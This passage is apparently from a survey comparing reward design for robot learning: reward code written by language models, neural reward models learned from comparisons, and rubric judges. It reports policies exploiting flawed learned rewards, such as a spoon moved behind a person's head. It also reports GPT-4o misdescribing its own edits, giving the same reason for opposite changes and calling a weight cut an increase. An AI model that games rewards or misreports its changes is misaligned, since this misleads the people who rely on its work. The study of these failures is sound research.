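| Code and network together | 99% | 100% |

The network was better than the code at folding cloth and moving a container of water without spilling, probably because a cloth's state is hard to describe with a few named variables.

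CoRe used 500 comparisons for each robot-arm task, a tenth as many as RL-VLM-F. An average run took 2.15 hours and cost $0.37 in model fees. When comparing two videos, Gemini favoured the one with more progress 52% of the time and the other 15% of the time, and gave no preference in the rest. CoRe trains the network only on pairs where Gemini gave a preference, and about 77% of those preferences are right.

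ICPL may collect too few answers for such a check. Its choices imply 36 ordered pairs by the start of the last round. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues measured how well their check predicted which racing agents would do better after training, and it was comfortably better than guessing only once it had about 100 saved comparisons. Their own runs collected at most 40, so they doubt that the check helped much.

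### Comparing the designs

| | What the language model writes | What people supply | Statistical fit | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPL | The whole reward program | Best and worst of six videos in five rounds, then one overall winner | None | 30 policies; two to three days with a volunteer |
| REvolve | The whole reward program | 1,400 votes, with ticked comments | A rating for each program, but not the reward itself | 112 policies; one to two weeks on 16 processors |
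| LGPL | Five settings for an existing reward | A description and one ranking of four | The five settings | One policy in advance, then none |
| CoRe | Part of the reward, as code | A written goal; an AI model makes the comparisons | A neural network for the rest of the reward | About two hours |

The training times come from different simulators and hardware, so they can be compared only roughly. The number of policies trained is a better guide, and it matters most when many people want different things. If a hundred users each want their own style of walking, LGPL needs a hundred short rankings, while ICPL would have to train 3,000 policies. LGPL loses this advantage for a single new task on a new robot, because someone first has to write the reward terms and train the general policy.

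### Votes are easier to automate than comments

REvolve collects votes and comments together, but in the Gran Turismo system of Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, a vision-language model votes and a person comments only on the driver that wins the vote. The language model then uses the comment to revise the reward code. The instruction was to win races while respecting the rules and showing good sportsmanship.

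The researchers ran each of three versions ten times, with four rounds per run. They called a driver valid if it spent no more time off the track or touching other cars than Sony's champion-level racing agent, GT Sophy, did in its test runs.

| Version | Valid drivers | Drivers that finished ahead of GT Sophy's average |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained agents per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
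| One trained agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five trained agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person's comments cut the number of valid drivers from ten to three. Training one agent per round instead of five cut it only to eight. All the comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the game and the method, so an ordinary player's comments might have helped less.

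The model's votes were a good substitute for human ones when it received recorded data on each car's movements as well as the videos. They agreed with the judgements of ten people familiar with the game 74% of the time, and those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. When the model had only the videos, as the people did, its agreement with them fell to 63%.

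## Where does reward code fail, and does being readable help?

Mistakes in reward code can go unnoticed even though the code is readable. In one of ICPL's human trials, a sign error turned GPT-4o's penalty for force into a reward for it, and the error remained through all four revisions. Readability does make such a mistake easier to find and measure once someone looks. Reward models learned from comparisons can fail at least as badly, and finding out why takes more work.

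*CDRRM* (2026), a paper on judging written answers by explicit criteria, describes ordinary reward models as opaque and prone to reward hacking. By contrast, the humanoid's whole reward program fits on a page, and every term has a name.

### A penalty that rewards force

The mistake occurred in the Humanoid run in which a volunteer chose a slower runner over the fastest. Without two similar terms, the first program worked like this:

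```python
force_penalty = exp(-total_force / temperature)
total = speed_reward + 0.5 * upright_reward - 0.01 * force_penalty
```

Here `total_force` is the sum of the forces at all the joints. A programmer can discourage force by subtracting the force itself, or by adding a term like this exponential, which is largest when the force is zero. GPT-4o mixed up the two and subtracted the exponential, so the humanoid loses fewer points when it uses more force. At a temperature of 1, it loses 0.01 points a step with no force, 0.0037 with a total force of 1, and 0.00007 with a total force of 5.

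GPT-4o changed the temperature in every later round:

| Round | Temperature | GPT-4o's comment on the temperature | Weight | Points lost with no force | Points lost with a force of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| 2 | 0.1 | "decreased to make it more significant" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0000005 |
| 3 | 0.15 | "increased to try to make it effective" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00003 |
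| 4 | 0.2 | "increased to make it more significant" | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.25 | – | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

Lowering the temperature in round two made the term almost zero for any humanoid that moves. In round four, GPT-4o raised the temperature and gave the same reason it had given for lowering it. It also described the weight in that round as a "slight increase for more impact", although the weight had just gone down from 0.02 to 0.015.

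ICPL's instructions may have encouraged these changes. The reward trace for this term was probably flat and close to zero, and the prompt suggests changing the scale or temperature of a flat term. GPT-4o kept doing that and never changed the sign. Correcting only the sign wouldn't have helped much, because at these temperatures the term is too small to influence a moving humanoid. The temperature would also have to be about as large as the forces the humanoid normally uses.

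The names of the terms make the mistake easy to miss. Yu and colleagues describe this term and the two like it as penalties, as their names suggest, but the arithmetic doesn't make them penalties. GPT-4o's programs for the jumping task also label such terms as penalties but correctly add them. Someone who only checked that every penalty had a minus sign would approve the faulty program and reject the correct one.

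Even in the jumping programs, one term does something different from what its name suggests. In round four, GPT-4o lowered the temperature of the contact-force penalty to 0.1, to "significantly increase sensitivity to contact forces". At that temperature, a contact force of 1 reduces the term from 1 to 0.00005, so a light touch and a hard landing both earn almost nothing. If the sensors read zero in the air, only a humanoid with both feet off the floor earns the full point. The term is therefore useless for discouraging hard landings, but it may have helped the humanoid jump by rewarding it for being in the air.

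The volunteers saw only videos, so they couldn't have noticed any of this. These conclusions come from reading the published code. Yu and colleagues don't report a run with the sign corrected.

### What would have caught the mistake?

Tayal and colleagues point out that reward code has to compile, run and match the stated intent. Automatic checks often cover only compiling and running. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a program passes if it has the right inputs, avoids forbidden symbols and returns finite numbers for one simulation step, so GPT-4o's inverted penalty would pass.

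A simple test of whether the reward code matches its intent would be to double the force, keep everything else the same and check that the reward goes down. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) argue for evaluating reward functions before choosing an algorithm to train on them, and present eight sanity checks to do so. They applied the checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them.

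Another option is to compare the program's ranking of trajectories with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for this, but warns that it can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants. The metric probably wouldn't have caught the inverted penalty, because the faulty terms are too small to change the ranking.

The maximum effect of these terms, 0.06 points a step, is easy to calculate because the code is readable. A neural reward model has no line of code that shows the most that force can add to the reward. Readability also helped in Eureka's humanoid demonstration, where a person noticed that GPT-4 had dropped an earlier penalty and asked it to restore the penalty. But in both cases someone had to read the code closely, and ICPL doesn't require anyone to do that.

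### Four numbers that half the experts got wrong

Even people who understand every part of a reward function can misjudge the behaviour it will produce. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a very simple world. All of them had experience of reinforcement learning, and they ranged from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher.

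The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

One participant chose these:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
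|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and keep drinking. The reward still looks reasonable, since the agent gets the most for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the least for being both. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. If the agent reaches the food without getting thirsty, it earns 2.7 points on the way, about 10 while it eats, and about −9 on the thirsty walk back. The whole trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, while staying at the water for that long earns 8.4.

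Of the 30 participants, 16 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most participants (83%) had judged how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The available algorithms could learn from the score itself, so no participant needed to invent a reward, but 97% did.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward that works well with one learning algorithm can fail with another, which they call overfitting. They trained agents on 107 of the participants' rewards with four standard algorithms, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. The rank correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave the agent about 232,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with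 A2C. In a repeat with 30 agents per algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000.

Changing the settings of a single algorithm had a similar effect. Rankings of 5,196 rewards under three values of the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. Chance differences between training runs lower such correlations, so the true correlations may be somewhat higher.

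Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 had overfitted by the researchers' definition, meaning that one of their earlier rewards beat their final choice by more than 20,000 fed steps with at least one of three algorithms. That is a fairly small margin, since 5,000 episodes have a million steps. The test also didn't use the participants' own algorithms, so it can't show whether their final rewards worked better with them. The comparison of 107 rewards across algorithms is stronger evidence, although it comes from only one small grid.

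### Does revising rewards by retraining carry the same risk?

ICPL and Eureka choose rewards much as these participants did, but try more of them. An ICPL run trains 30 policies with the same algorithm and settings, while the participants tried about four rewards each. The winning program is the one this algorithm happened to learn best from. An RLHF reward model depends less on this kind of selection, because training fits it to people's answers rather than to the success of the finished policy.

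*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides indirect evidence that revision may adapt rewards to the algorithm. It measures how far each round's best reward is from the official one, using a distance that ignores certain changes that can't affect the best policy. A distance of 0 means the two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten robot-arm tasks, most methods started at about 0.2 and moved slightly further away over five rounds. The distance rose significantly in 10 of 40 combinations of method and task, and fell in only one.

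The policies improved even though the rewards didn't get closer to the official one. Revision may have mostly made the rewards easier for one algorithm to learn from, or it may have found equally good rewards of a different form. The study used only one learning algorithm on each benchmark, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

Overfitting matters little to someone who only wants one good policy, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward. It matters more if they want to reuse the reward on a new robot or with a better algorithm. However, a better algorithm might also make the exact reward less important. The researchers chose a fairly weak algorithm for the robot-arm tasks because a stronger one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward.

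### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether neural reward models fail even with plenty of data. They trained each model on 52,326 comparisons, labeled without errors using a ground-truth reward, and then used the model to train a simulated robot arm.

| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
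|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a low signed distance instead of a short distance. For example, a spoon 10 centimetres in front of the mouth is at +10, the mouth is at 0 and a point behind the head is at −10. Both rules predict nearly all the training comparisons correctly, but the signed rule gives a higher reward for moving the spoon behind the head than for feeding the person. The model gave the bad policy an average total of 277 points and the good one 124.

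Several rewards can explain the same answers in this case, and variable names would help. A language model that sees which variables hold the positions of the spoon and the mouth would probably reward a short distance between them. Code has a clearer advantage in the scratching task. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. A program can state all three conditions in one line. The network had the information it needed but never learned the rule, even when it was made larger or given more data. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added a variable that recorded whether the robot had just scratched.

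The test was harder on reward models than normal RLHF is, because the researchers collected all the comparisons before training the policy. If they had kept collecting them during training, someone could have rejected the first video of a spoon behind the head. But more training data of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the problem, and the models' high accuracy didn't reveal it either.

Neural reward models can also be partly inspected. Tien and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The map showed that the reward rose slightly with joint speed. This small effect became large because the arm could spin much faster than it had in the training data. The same kind of test would reveal GPT-4o's inverted penalty, so readable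 code isn't essential for finding such faults, but it makes it much easier to see how to fix them.

Neither kind of inspection shows what a policy has learned. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right. Agents could learn to run right instead of looking for the coin, and reading a correct reward for getting the coin wouldn't reveal this.

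### When there is no variable to measure

ICPL, like Eureka, limits GPT-4 to the simulator's variables. This is rarely a problem for a simulated humanoid, since the simulator records every position, speed and force. But if no variable measures what a person cares about, GPT-4 can't write a reward term for it.

Missing variables are a problem for neural reward models too. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot could do the task, but the reward model had no way to learn that the food mattered.

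Camera images have no variable for whether a cloth is folded. A programmer could add a detector that recognises folded cloth, but the reward would depend on a neural network again. A vision-language model can also judge the images directly, but in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, such a judge was least accurate on the best policies. On those policies, its ratings differed from the official score by an average of 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.23 for human raters.

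Real robots can measure some quantities with sensors but must estimate others, such as how fast a humanoid is moving across the floor. However, the robot needs the reward only during training, so DrEureka, an extension of Eureka, designs rewards and trains policies in simulation. It tests how far the simulated physics can change before the policy fails, and a language model uses these limits to decide how much to vary the physics in training. The researchers then compare the resulting policies on the real robot. Training in simulation doesn't help if the robot has to learn in the real world, or if the simulator leaves out something that matters.

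A variable that could prevent a failure only helps if someone thinks to use it in the reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that scratched a patient's itch and got a good official score, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The simulator records contact force, so reward code could have limited it. Someone who only watched the video could easily have missed the problem, because force is hard to see.

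### Written criteria instead of code

A program can count the words in an answer or check that code passes its tests, but it can't calculate whether an explanation is clear. Researchers have therefore turned to rubrics, lists of criteria in ordinary language that a language model uses to judge answers. For a request to explain vaccines to a child, the rubric might require correct facts, no jargon and a friendly tone.

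Several recent systems learn to write rubrics from people's choices between answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another uses it to choose between two answers. Training rewards both models when the final choice matches the recorded preference. *OpenRubrics* (2025) divides the work the same way and can reuse a saved rubric for the same prompt.

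*C2* (2026) trains a judge with a relatively small number of comparisons:

1. The researchers take 5,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference data.
2. For each pair, they generate rubrics that help the judge make the right choice and rubrics that mislead it. With Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, they obtained both kinds for 4,648 pairs.
3. The judge trains on all 5,000 pairs without rubrics, and on the 4,648 pairs once with a helpful rubric and once with a misleading one. This makes 14,296 training examples. Including misleading rubrics presumably teaches the judge not to trust a rubric blindly.

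The main comparison is with a reasoning reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, trained on the same pairs without rubrics. C2 averaged 78.5% accuracy. The reasoning reward model could match that accuracy when given rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large.

C2's 5,000 comparisons are about a hundred times as many as ICPL's 49. If a person took a minute to read and compare two answers, 5,000 pairs would take 83 hours. But some conventional reward models use far more data. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) reports that the strongest small public reward models, the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, were trained on 26 million pairs. It recommends using such a model when one exists for the kind of task at hand. In its tests, trained reward models did better than its own method, which prompts a general language model and needs no preference data.

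A rubric has much in common with reward code. A language model writes both using what it already knows about the task, and people can read and edit the result. However, ICPL writes one program for a whole task, while these systems write a new rubric for each prompt. A rubric also needs a model to interpret it. *CDRRM* writes the reward for a pair of answers as

$$R(x, y_1, y_2) = r_\theta\big(x, y_1, y_2, \{c_1, \dots, c_k\}\big)$$

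where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the criteria. The function $r_\theta$ is still a neural network. Anyone can read the criteria, but they can't tell from them how much weight the network gives to each one, or whether it applies them correctly.

Reward code at least does exactly the calculation written down, even if its name suggests something else. The criteria in a rubric can all sound sensible and still lead to worse judgements. *CDRRM* criticises earlier systems for vague, overlapping criteria, which could make a judge count the same quality twice. When the reasoning reward model in the *C2* experiments wrote its own rubrics, it judged less accurately than it did without any.
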